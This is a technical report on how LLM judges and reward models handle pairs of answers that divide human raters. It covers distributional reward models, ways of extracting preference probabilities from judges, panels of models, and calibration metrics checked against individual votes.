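They then trained reward models from Llama-3-8B on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated scores, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two answers when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for an agreed winner than to the gap for an agreed tie.

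Training on every individual vote didn't fix this. Zhang and colleagues measured how well a small gap between a model's scores for two answers identified pairs that strongly divided people. All the reward models that gave each answer a single score had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance, whether they were trained on majority labels or on all the votes. This is a warning about preference probabilities, because a Bradley–Terry reward model already produces one, and its closeness to 0.5 didn't usefully indicate whether people were divided.

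Distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each answer, did better. One type predicts a mean and a variance, so an answer that some people love and others hate should get a high variance. Another predicts how raters' scores would spread from 1 to 5. The best AUROC for distinguishing divided pairs from agreed ones rose from 0.494 to 0.615 on MultiPref and from 0.489 to 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The mean-and-variance model picked the preferred answer about as often as the best single-score model, 66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref. The gain in AUROC is modest, and even the best model would rank a divided pair as more divisive than an agreed one only about 65% of the time.

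### What LLM judges do when people are divided

Zhang and colleagues also ran an LLM judge on the same kinds of pairs, using an Arena-Hard benchmark prompt that allows ties. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge named a winner.

| How the raters voted | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
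| Divided, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was less likely to name a winner when people thought the answers equally good, at least on MultiPref, but it was no less likely to name one when people strongly disagreed. Naming a winner despite disagreement isn't necessarily a mistake if the judge's task is to name the majority's choice, since a 3–1 vote has a winner. The test counted only verdicts, so it can't show whether the judge's token probabilities were closer to 0.5 on pairs that divided people.

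The more serious problem is that the judge favours certain kinds of answer on pairs where raters disagreed. When one answer in such a pair complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers refused, it favoured those that encouraged the user to seek professional help and disfavoured those that plainly said the model could not comply.

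Such leanings can make a benchmark penalize one policy. Zhang and colleagues used their distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, which uses an LLM judge to score answers to real users' requests. In 21 of them, some systems complied while others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. In another six, a system asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred another answer in five of them.

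Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving divisive prompts out of general benchmarks. That would stop the penalty, but it would also hide the disagreement, much as HelpSteer2's original release did. If a benchmark could estimate preference shares accurately, it could keep these prompts. A refusal that 45% of people prefer would then count as 0.45 of a win instead of none.

### Is the disagreement just error?

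Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between raters reflects individual preferences, since length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt influenced more than 75% of it. This weakens the defense of majority voting as a way to remove raters' mistakes. Errors in the answers, which some raters may miss or take more seriously than others, played a part in only 14% of the divided pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

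Their reading of the pairs can't show whether raters' preferences really differ, however, because two responses may differ in length and split the raters without any rater having a stable preference about length. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a finding that people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Suppose all raters prefer the same response in every pair, but each has an independent 15% chance of choosing the other by mistake. Two judgments of the same pair by one rater would then differ about 25% of the time, and four raters would disagree on about 48% of pairs, more than the 39% of MultiPref pairs that were divided.

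But random slips don't easily explain pairs where some people significantly prefer one answer and others significantly prefer the other. They also can't explain why knowing who a rater is helps to predict that person's next rating. Gordon and colleagues predicted how individual people would rate the toxicity of comments on a scale from 0 to 4. A standard model, which makes one prediction per comment, was off by 0.90 points on average. A model that was also given the rater's identity was off by 0.61, even on comments that nobody in its training data had rated. Some of that improvement may come from people using the scale differently, but that is also a stable difference between people. For preferences between AI answers, the cleanest test for random slips would be to ask the same raters about the same pairs twice.

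The choice between treating dissent as noise and treating it as signal has a large effect on the resulting number. Xu and Jurgens trace the noise approach to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene. It assumes that each item has one true label and alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate the true labels, giving more weight to reliable raters.
2. Estimate each rater's reliability from how well that person's votes match the estimated labels.

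Suppose the method estimates that every rater is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and that A and B were equally likely to be right beforehand. If 60 of 100 raters choose B, the odds that B is right are (0.6/0.4)²⁰ to 1, a probability of 0.9997. The share of raters who prefer B is 0.60.

A persistent minority fares even worse under this method. If the same 40 people disagree with the majority every time, the method rates them as always wrong and counts their votes for A as evidence for B. This would be reasonable if they had misread the instructions, but not if they simply preferred shorter answers.

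Other models learn from dissent by predicting each rater's labels separately. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) takes this approach but warns that if a developer reweights the individual predictions to better match majority labels, raters who often dissent may lose even more influence than they would in a majority vote.

Which kind of model fits depends on whether the question has a correct answer. If it does, something like Dawid and Skene's method is appropriate, because people who get the answer wrong are not expressing a preference. A choice between a long answer and a short one has no true label for the method to estimate.

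### What a single probability leaves out

Even an accurate preference share doesn't show why people disagree. A share of 0.60 could mean that the prompt has two reasonable readings, in which case the system should perhaps have asked a clarifying question. It could mean that people want different amounts of detail, which a setting could fix. Or it could mean that 40% of raters noticed an error that the other 60% missed, in which case the minority is right.

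The share also leaves out how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 people mildly prefer B, while B serves the other 40 badly:

| | Rating by 60 people | Rating by 40 people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 7 | 8 | 7.4 |
| Answer B | 8 | 2 | 5.6 |

The preference share is 0.60 for B, but A has a much higher average rating. If the 40 people had given B a 7 instead of a 2, B's average would be 7.6 and it would come out ahead, with the same preference share. (Averaging assumes that one person's 2 means the same as another's, which is debatable.)

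Votes can reflect some information about preference strength if people with mild preferences choose inconsistently. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that a person for whom B is better than A by an amount *d*, on a scale from 0 to 1, chooses B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). A larger β means more consistent choices. With β = 5, the 60 people in the example would choose B about 62% of the time, and the other 40 would choose it about 5% of the time. The preference share for B would then be about 0.39, which favors A.

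But votes cannot recover strength of preference in general, however many there are. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, every method of turning votes into a choice has some populations where it falls well short of the best possible average satisfaction. For β = 5, their result implies that the best possible average can be about 2.5 times what the method achieves. A simple partial remedy is to ask about strength directly, as MultiPref did by having raters mark a preference as slight or significant.

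### Probabilities by group

A judge could report a separate probability for each group to show who disagrees. An overall share of 0.60 might be 0.60 in both halves of a population, or 0.90 in one half and 0.30 in the other. The overall share is the average of the group shares, weighted by group size, so a developer who has the group shares can recalculate it for a different mix of users.

*NUTMEG* (2025) is a statistical model that estimates differences between groups of raters from human labels. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it estimates each rater's competence and is designed to filter out careless answers. However, it assumes one correct label for each group rather than one for everybody, so a minority group's view can survive the filtering. The model requires each rater's group as an input.

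Demographic groups can be a crude guide to how individuals judge. Xu and Jurgens warn that demographic traits don't consistently explain disagreement in tasks such as judging sentiment or word similarity. When Gordon and colleagues gave their model the raters' groups but not their identities, its average error fell only from 0.90 to 0.81. Adding the raters' identities lowered it to 0.61.

### Choosing a jury

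Gordon and colleagues therefore built their system, jury learning, around individual raters. They trained it on 107,620 social media comments, each with toxicity ratings from five people, out of 17,280 raters in total. To classify a new comment, it works as follows:

1. The developer fills the seats of a jury, for instance by asking for six women and six men, with a certain number from each political affiliation.
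2. The system draws raters from the dataset who fit those seats.
3. It predicts how each of them would rate the comment, based on the text, the person's earlier ratings and the person's groups, and averages the predictions.
4. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median result, along with how often different juries would have reached a different decision.

The system can also find the smallest change to the jury's composition that would reverse the jury's decision. The vote is still a single number, but anyone who can see the composition knows which population it describes.

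Jury learning reduced error most for the raters whose ratings the standard model had predicted least accurately. The standard model's average error was 0.83 points for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. With jury learning, the errors were 0.62 and 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries for a hypothetical platform. The 16 juries they could analyse gave non-White raters 2.9 times the representation they had in the dataset. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard model's decisions, mostly on comments that divided people more than usual. This shows that the choice of population affects decisions in practice, but not that the new decisions were better. A developer could pick jurors to get a predetermined result, so Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition. The method also raises privacy concerns because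 it needs personal information about raters, including traits such as sexual orientation if developers want to select for them.

### Ensembles that match the split

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for personal information in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They replace the single reward model with an ensemble of *k* reward functions, each with a weight αⱼ, and the weights sum to 1. Each function picks a winner in every pair. The ensemble's probability for B is the total weight of the functions that prefer B:

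$$\hat p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}[r_j(B) > r_j(A)]$$

Here r_j(A) and r_j(B) are the scores that function *j* gives the two answers. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if its average squared error against the true preference share is at most ε:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[(\hat p(x) - p^*(x))^2\right] \le \varepsilon$$

This requirement is stricter than ordinary calibration because the probability has to be close to the true share on individual pairs. The left-hand side is also the part of the expected Brier score that a judge can reduce.

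A small ensemble can meet this requirement. If we draw *k* people at random and use their preferences as equally weighted reward functions, the fraction who prefer B on any pair has variance p\*(1 − p\*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected average squared error over all pairs is therefore also at most 1/(4k), so at least one set of *k* people must meet this bound. For ε = 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points, 25 functions are enough, however large the population is.

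The proof shows that a good ensemble exists but not how to find it, since nobody can observe people's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt where the share of people who prefer each answer is known for every pair. In practice, they add one reward model at a time and train each on the error left by the earlier ones.

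Ensembles of two to four models were tested on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, one of which used model-based scores instead of human votes. On new prompts, the ensembles had a lower squared error than any single model that only picks winners could achieve. But a single accurate probability also beats a verdict when people are divided, so this comparison doesn't show that ensembles are better than probabilities.

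Besides a probability, an ensemble offers a set of consistent viewpoints. A developer can train a separate system on each reward function and let users choose among them, or show answers from several. But these viewpoints may not belong to any real people. For the 100 questions that split people 60 to 40, at least two different ensembles are perfectly calibrated. One has a function with weight 0.6 that always prefers B and a function with weight 0.4 that always prefers A. Another has five equally weighted functions, each of which prefers A on a different set of 40 questions, arranged so that exactly two of the five prefer A on any given question. The first ensemble implies that the same people are in the minority every time, while the second implies that the minority changes from question to question. A developer can't tell which is right from the preference shares alone.

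## How can a probability be obtained from an existing judge?

Before a judge can report a preference share, it has to produce some number between 0 and 1. A developer who already has a judge and doesn't want to retrain it can get that number in four ways:

| Source of the probability | What the developer needs | Calls per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" | A model that returns token probabilities | 2 |
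| A number written in the reply | Any model | 1 or 2 |
| Vote share over repeated runs | A model whose answers vary between runs | About 12 |
| Vote share of a panel | Several different models | 1 or 2 per model |

Where the table gives two calls, the second shows the answers in the opposite order.

### The probabilities of the answer tokens

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token *t* in its vocabulary a score z_t, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

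$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The developer keeps only the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescales them to add up to 1:

$$p = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)+P(B)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{z_A-z_B}}$$

Services that expose token probabilities return them as logarithms. If these are −0.92 for "A" and −0.60 for "B", the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.55, and p is 0.55 / (0.40 + 0.55) = 0.58. The remaining 0.05 belongs to other tokens. Some of those may be the same answer in another form, such as a "B" with a space in front, and the developer should add their probabilities to that answer's total. If most of the probability is on other tokens, the model was probably about to write something else, and p means little.

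Averaging the probabilities from both answer orders reduces position bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose a judge would give B a probability of 0.73 without bias, but adds 1.5 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. B then gets 0.92 in first place and 0.38 in second, for an average of 0.65. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability would recover 0.73 exactly, but this method gives extreme values a lot of weight. For example, the average of 0.9999 and 0.2 is 0.60, but averaging their log-odds gives a probability of 0.98.

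This method takes the least compute and time of the four, since each call produces a single token and the two calls can run at the same time.

### Which providers return token probabilities

Many recent commercial models don't return token probabilities, or return them only under certain settings. The OpenAI forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* includes a working request for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, which doesn't reason before answering. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI's reasoning models had not offered token probabilities since o1-preview. Some later models do when reasoning is off. A developer in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got them from GPT-5.4 with this setting, but the same request failed on GPT-5.4-mini. Another user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return an empty list of probabilities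 when the request also requires a fixed JSON format, which many judging systems use.

Some of Google's newer models don't return token probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the forum user J_Kvt got none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash, although Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them. According to an error message posted in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro don't support them.

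These reports are about models older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and support can change from one release to the next, so a developer should send a test request to the exact model. A developer who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware doesn't have this problem, because the software has every logit, but a company that hosts the model may not return token probabilities. The company that hosted gpt-oss-120b for most of the experiments in *Cherry-pick Override* didn't, so the part of the work that needed them used a different host.

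### After written reasoning

Even with full access, the answer token's probability is of little use once the judge has reasoned its way to a decision. As described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that explanations narrow a judge's distribution, using models from 2024. *Cherry-pick Override* reports a more recent and more extreme case.

The judges in that study read a claim with its evidence and decided whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. They often took a side when the benchmark label was "conflicting". The probe tested whether the probability that gpt-oss-120b assigned to its verdict word would reveal any doubt in those cases. The required format put a reasoning field before the verdict.

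Across 279 responses, the verdict the judge gave had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. In all 57 cases where the judge took a side on conflicting evidence, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens. An earlier version of the probe, which asked for a single letter, did no better. The next most likely tokens after the chosen letter were punctuation marks and fragments of text, and each of the other three letters had a probability below one in 20 billion.

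A verdict can have a token probability above 0.9999 and still change when a different company runs the model. The two hosts ran the same model with the same prompt on the same 279 claims, and their verdicts differed on 62 of them.

The reason is easier to see by writing *r* for the text of the reasoning. The judge's overall probability of choosing B is an average over everything it might have written:

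$$P(B) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(B \mid r)$$

Reading the verdict token's probability after one piece of reasoning gives only P(B | r), the probability of B given that reasoning, which is close to 0 or 1. A developer can instead ask for the verdict without reasoning, which makes the judge somewhat less accurate on pairs that need working through, or sample many pieces of reasoning and count how often each answer wins.

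### Asking for a number

Any model can write a probability in its reply. Of the four methods, only this one lets the developer ask directly for the preference share, for instance with "Out of 100 users of this product, how many would prefer B?" Token probabilities and vote shares come from asking which answer is better.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li and colleagues counted a reply as invalid if its stated probabilities didn't sum to within 0.025 of 1, or if its verdict wasn't the label it gave the highest probability. These checks catch malformed replies but not inaccurate probabilities. Getting replies with stated probabilities from GPT-4.1 mini cost about $0.39 per 1,000 judgments.

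A judge's stated confidence may also measure something other than what the developer wants to know. In *Cherry-pick Override*, each model in the main panel (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) stated its confidence. Their average confidence was fairly well calibrated on claims with one-sided evidence, with an expected calibration error of 0.07. But average confidence was 0.93 when the panel correctly took a side and 0.90 when it took a side despite conflicting evidence. One claim with conflicting evidence was "face masks cause hypoxia". The evidence refuted it for healthy people, with a qualification for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

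The newer judges identified more of the mixed evidence when asked about it directly. GPT-5.6 Terra gave one-sided verdicts on 44 of the claims labelled "conflicting". When asked in a fresh conversation whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, it answered yes for 29 of them (66%), compared with only 7.5% of the claims on which a one-sided verdict was correct. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar pattern. These results suggest asking a judge how people would divide rather than how confident it is. However, recognizing mixed evidence in a text is easier than predicting people's preferences, and Lail's judge, as described earlier, was poor at predicting how raters divide.

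### Counting votes over repeated runs

To get a run share, the developer asks the same judge about the same pair many times, showing the two responses in each order half the time and sampling with enough randomness for the answers to vary. CVS Health's *Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification*, a guide to software for this kind of sampling, notes that the method works with any model and needs no token probabilities, but costs more and takes longer. At about $12 per 1,000 judgments with GPT-6 Astra, twelve runs on each of 1,000 pairs would cost nearly $150.

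More runs make the run share more precise, but it still measures only how often the judge picks a given response. If a judge is very consistent, its run share is nearly always 0 or 1, so repeated runs add little information.

When the votes do vary, a developer can learn from labelled examples how to interpret them. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, do this for judges that reason before answering and may call a tie. Their method uses the full count of votes:

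1. Run the judge *n* times and count the votes for A (c_A), for B (c_B) and for a tie (c_0).
2. Compute the margin s = ½ log((c_B + 1)/(c_A + 1)) and the tie evidence t = log((c_0 + 1)/(n + 1)).
3. Give B the weight exp(βs), A the weight exp(−βs) and a tie the weight exp(η + γt), then divide each by their sum to get three probabilities.
4. Choose the label with the smallest expected error, counting 1 for confusing a tie with a win and 2 for naming the wrong winner.

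Dadkhahi and colleagues fit the constants β, η and γ on a small labelled set, using a proper scoring rule for ordered outcomes. The rule in step 4 amounts to naming a winner only when its probability of winning is above one half, and otherwise calling a tie.

For an illustration, take β = 2, η = log 4 and γ = 1, and compare two sets of twelve votes:

| Votes for B, A and tie | Probability of B | Probability of A | Probability of a tie | Majority vote | Calibrated decision |
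|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.38 | B | Tie |
| 9, 0, 3 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.11 | B | B |

Dadkhahi and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from the benchmark RewardBench 2 and on two sets of machine translations. They used about 5% of the items for fitting and averaged the results over 100 random splits. These are the accuracies for five of the eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge:

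| Task | Majority vote, 4 runs | Majority vote, 12 runs | Calibrated, 4 runs | Calibrated, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 45.0% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 65.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 65.0% | 63.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| Chinese to English | 51.5% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 60.7% |
| English to German | 44.2% | 46.7% | 51.0% | 51.6% |

With twelve runs, the calibrated method beat majority voting on all eight tasks, by 4.9 to 14.2 percentage points. Using more than twelve runs added little on most tasks. The same pattern held on RewardBench 2 for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B. In a separate comparison on the Chinese translations, the calibrated judge agreed with the majority of the other human raters more often than seven of the eight individual raters did.

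Much of the gain seems to come from getting the number of ties right. On the factuality task, 53% of pairs were ties, but majority voting called only about 6% ties. On the Chinese translations it called too many, about 49% when the true figure was 18%. A judge's tie rate depends heavily on the prompt. Across three wordings of one translation prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's tie rate ranged from 12.4% to 37.6%. In the main comparison, the calibrated method also used labelled examples that majority voting didn't. A majority vote with an adjusted threshold for ties would have been a stronger baseline.

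Fitting the constants takes little labelling, since most of the improvement came with the first 60 to 80 examples. But constants fitted on one task don't always suit another. For instance, constants fitted on the German translations usually made results on the Chinese ones worse.

The resulting probabilities are closer to majority confidence than to a preference share. The correct label for each translation pair was the majority of six human ratings, and the RewardBench 2 labels were based on which answers the benchmark accepts. To get preference shares, a developer would have to fit the constants to individual human votes.

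### A panel of different models

A panel asks several models for a verdict and reports the fraction that choose B. Its advantage over repeated runs of a single model is that different models might make different mistakes. In *Cherry-pick Override*, reporting the split would have exposed about half of the panel's errors on conflicting evidence. Of the 27 such errors with complete votes, 13 came from two judges choosing the same side while the third declined to take one, and the other 14 were unanimous.

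Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured how well a much larger panel reproduces the split in human labels. Their 32 models came from ten providers and included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of three tasks in ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 human labels per item that Lail also used. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In αNLI, it is to choose which of two explanations better accounts for a pair of observations. Each model gave only a label, at temperature 0.

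For each item, they compared the panel's vote shares with the human ones and added up the squared differences over the labels. Call the average of this error E. If *m* random people labelled each item instead, their expected error would be J/m, where J is larger when people disagree more. Setting the two equal gives the number of people that the panel is worth:

$$m = \frac{J}{E}$$

| Task | Worth of 32 judges, in people | Projected limit with more such judges |
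|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.30 | 2.39 |
| SNLI | 3.75 | 3.99 |
| αNLI | 3.44 | 3.66 |

A developer who wants to know how people divide on these items would do about as well by asking two to four people as by asking 32 models. αNLI is the closest of the three to a pairwise preference, because it has only two options. On αNLI, the panel's estimate of the share of people choosing each option was typically off by about 16 percentage points. On a different task, rating 1,000 online comments as toxic or not, another panel of 32 models did only as well as 1.49 people would.

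Adding judges doesn't help much because they tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same items. Suppose the errors of a single judge have variance *v*, and the errors of two judges have covariance *c*. The average of *m* judges then has variance

$$c + \frac{v-c}{m}$$

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. If *c* is a third of *v*, the variance is 0.50*v* with four judges, 0.35*v* with 32, and never less than 0.33*v*. If the judges' errors were independent, the variance with 32 judges would be 0.03*v*. The published figures imply that *c* was between about 0.32 and 0.42 of *v* in the three language tasks.

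Some of this shared error would remain even if every judge were perfectly accurate. The prompts asked for the right label, and when people split 60 to 40 on an item, the benchmark counts the majority's choice as right. If all 32 judges on a panel were perfect, they would all pick that choice, and the vote share would be 1.00. A panel's vote share can therefore become less informative as its judges improve, even though its verdicts become more accurate.

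Which models are on the panel matters more than how many. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. In all eight tests, including the toxicity task, they found a panel whose majority vote was more accurate and which was equivalent to 11% to 33% more people. The added models ranked between 15th and 32nd for individual accuracy and replaced strong models that largely duplicated one another. The panels were chosen and tested on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new ones. None of the tasks was about which of two AI answers people prefer.

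### Learning how much to trust each judge

Weak judges can also be useful when the goal is the probability that an answer is right. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, compared panels containing only the most accurate judges with panels containing all of them. Some of the judges were language models prompted to compare answers, and others were reward models. Both kinds of panel used labelled pairs to learn how much each vote should count. A judge that was right on *c* of *n* labelled pairs gets the weight

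$$w = \log\frac{c+1}{n-c+1}$$

A judge that was right on 80 of 100 pairs gets a weight of 1.35, and one that was right on 50 gets zero. A judge that was right on 30 gets −0.83, so its vote for B counts as evidence for A. The method adds the weights of the judges that chose B, subtracts the weights of those that chose A, and applies the logistic function to get the probability that B is better. Further corrections fitted on the same labels adjust for overconfidence.

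Li fitted the weights on half of each benchmark and tested them on the other half, across 100 random splits. The score was log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the right answer), so lower is better.

| Benchmark | Judges available | Log loss, best five | Log loss, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
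| LLMBar | 53 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

Li also proves that if the developer knew exactly how votes relate to the truth, extra votes could never make the best possible probability worse. This guarantee doesn't hold when labels are limited. Keeping all the judges was generally better, but it had no advantage over a panel of the ten best on LLMBar. Without the final correction, leaving out weak judges sometimes improved both the probabilities and the verdicts.

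The absolute differences are small. A log loss of 0.006 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.994, and 0.013 to about 0.987. Losses this low also show that the panels made almost no confident mistakes. On JudgeBench, giving just one right answer the method's minimum probability, 0.001, would add 0.039 to the average loss over the 175 test pairs. Each pair in these benchmarks has one right answer, so the results support keeping weak judges for estimating correctness. The weighting is unsuitable for preference shares because, like Dawid and Skene's method, it treats dissent as error.

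### Decision models

Decision models are built to return a probability for each option instead of text, so a developer can replace the judge with one rather than extract a number from it. One example is Jev, the hosted service mentioned earlier, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. The company's founder describes it in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026). The developer supplies the input and defines the possible outputs in advance. Jev then produces all its outputs in parallel, rather than one token after another as a chat model does.

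Almeida calls the training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" and contrasts it with training on human preferences or automatically checkable answers. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output, and responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports a median response time of 0.15 seconds for Jev and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra.

Jev has three output types. "Choice" gives probabilities over named options such as A and B, "Noul" gives the probability of yes to a yes-or-no question, and "Score" gives probabilities over the ordered levels of a rubric. Jev also returns a confidence value, but its formula is unpublished, so Li and colleagues used the largest label probability instead. Swapping the order of the two answers changed Jev's verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, so averaging over both orders is still worthwhile.

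Almeida writes that Jev is calibrated, by which he means that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. That is a weaker property than calibration. A judge that is right 60% of the time when it reports 0.8, and 70% of the time when it reports 0.95, has this property but is badly overconfident. Almeida also writes that Jev can't hallucinate. It can't invent text, since it writes none, but it can give a high probability to the wrong option. This report later covers independent tests of Jev's probabilities and of using them to decide when to consult a stronger judge.

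Jev is no longer the only option of this kind. Li and colleagues tested 21 decision models with downloadable weights. The best matched Jev's accuracy, but two from another developer, Convai Innovations, were near chance on preference pairs. Asking any of these models only which answer is better still doesn't specify which of the four meanings described earlier the probability has.

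## How can a reported probability be checked when people disagree?

A judge that accurately reports the share of people who prefer each option looks underconfident when a calibration test compares its reports with majority labels. Suppose 60% of people prefer B on each of 100 pairs, so the majority label is always B. A judge that reports 0.6 for B every time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.4, while a judge that reports 1 every time has an ECE of zero.

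Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, demonstrated the problem on real data, the SNLI portion of ChaosNLI. As a benchmark, they scored an imaginary "oracle" that reports exactly how the 100 raters divided on each item. The oracle's ECE was 0.25. RoBERTa, a small language model trained on the task, had an ECE of 0.14, which temperature scaling cut to 0.03. By this measure, RoBERTa was much better calibrated than the oracle, even though it got the majority label right on only 74% of items.

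The simplest fix is to score each report against individual votes. On the 100 pairs above, the judge that reports 0.6 gets a Brier score of 0.24, and the judge that reports 1 gets 0.40. Scoring against majority labels would give them 0.16 and 0, wrongly ranking the judge that reports 1 as better.

### Comparing the splits item by item

Individual votes don't cure ECE's other weakness, that a judge can be calibrated without telling pairs apart. Reporting 0.6 on every pair gives an ECE of zero if the true share is 0.9 on half of them and 0.3 on the rest. Baan and colleagues therefore compare the judge's distribution with the human one on each item, in three ways:

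- **Class frequency:** how far the reported shares are from the true ones, using total variation distance. With two options, this is the gap between p and p\*.
- **Ranking:** whether the judge puts the options in the same order as people do. With two options, this only tests whether it picks the majority's choice.
- **Entropy:** whether the judge's distribution is as spread out as the human one. With two options, entropy runs from 0 bits when everyone agrees to 1 bit for an even split.

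Other studies use squared error, Manhattan distance or Jensen–Shannon distance. Manhattan distance adds up the gaps over all the options, so it is twice the total variation distance. Jensen–Shannon distance compares the human distribution *P* and the judge's distribution *Q* with their midpoint *M*:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

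It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. If 70% of people prefer B, three possible reports score as follows:

| Measure | Report of 0.9 | Report of 0.5 | Report of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Total variation distance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
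| Entropy difference, in bits | −0.41 | +0.12 | 0 |
| Same winner as the majority | Yes | Tie | No |

The report of 0.3 gets a perfect entropy score because a 30–70 split is as uncertain as a 70–30 one. Entropy is therefore useful only alongside another measure. Jensen–Shannon distance penalizes 0.9 more than 0.5 because it gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Some papers report Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance, so its values are much smaller.

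Temperature scaling also did little for RoBERTa on the item-level measures, even though Baan and colleagues chose the temperature on the test items themselves to give the method its best chance. ECE fell by more than three quarters, but the average total variation distance only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. The scaled model made fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer nearly perfect ones. As a realistic target, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and used the split among those 20 as the prediction. Large errors were much rarer in these predictions than in those from either version of RoBERTa.

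A better correction fits the probabilities to the split in human labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tested this on ChaosNLI. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted to majority labels, left the models overconfident about how people divide, while methods fitted to the split mostly fixed this. When only majority labels were available, fitting the temperature to softened versions of them still cut expected calibration error from 11.6% to 2.7% for one model and from 10.6% to 4.2% for another.

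### How many raters a check needs

Few datasets have 100 raters per item. This is what smaller groups do to a pair with a true share of 0.7:

| Raters | Standard deviation of the observed share | Majority picks A | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 22% | None |
| 10 | 0.14 | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.05 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

With three raters, the majority label is wrong on more than a fifth of such pairs, and a perfect judge would be marked wrong on those pairs. A single person's label is even less reliable. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the average agreement of 13 language models with a held-out person was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Some of that drop would occur even if the models were perfect.

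Small groups of human labelers can also make judges' errors look more alike than they are, because an error in the human estimate shifts every judge's apparent error in the same direction. Li and colleagues measured how varied the errors of their 32 judges were, and expressed the result as the number of independent people whose labels would vary as much. On αNLI, the result was 6.5 people with all 100 human labels per item, but 4.3 with five.

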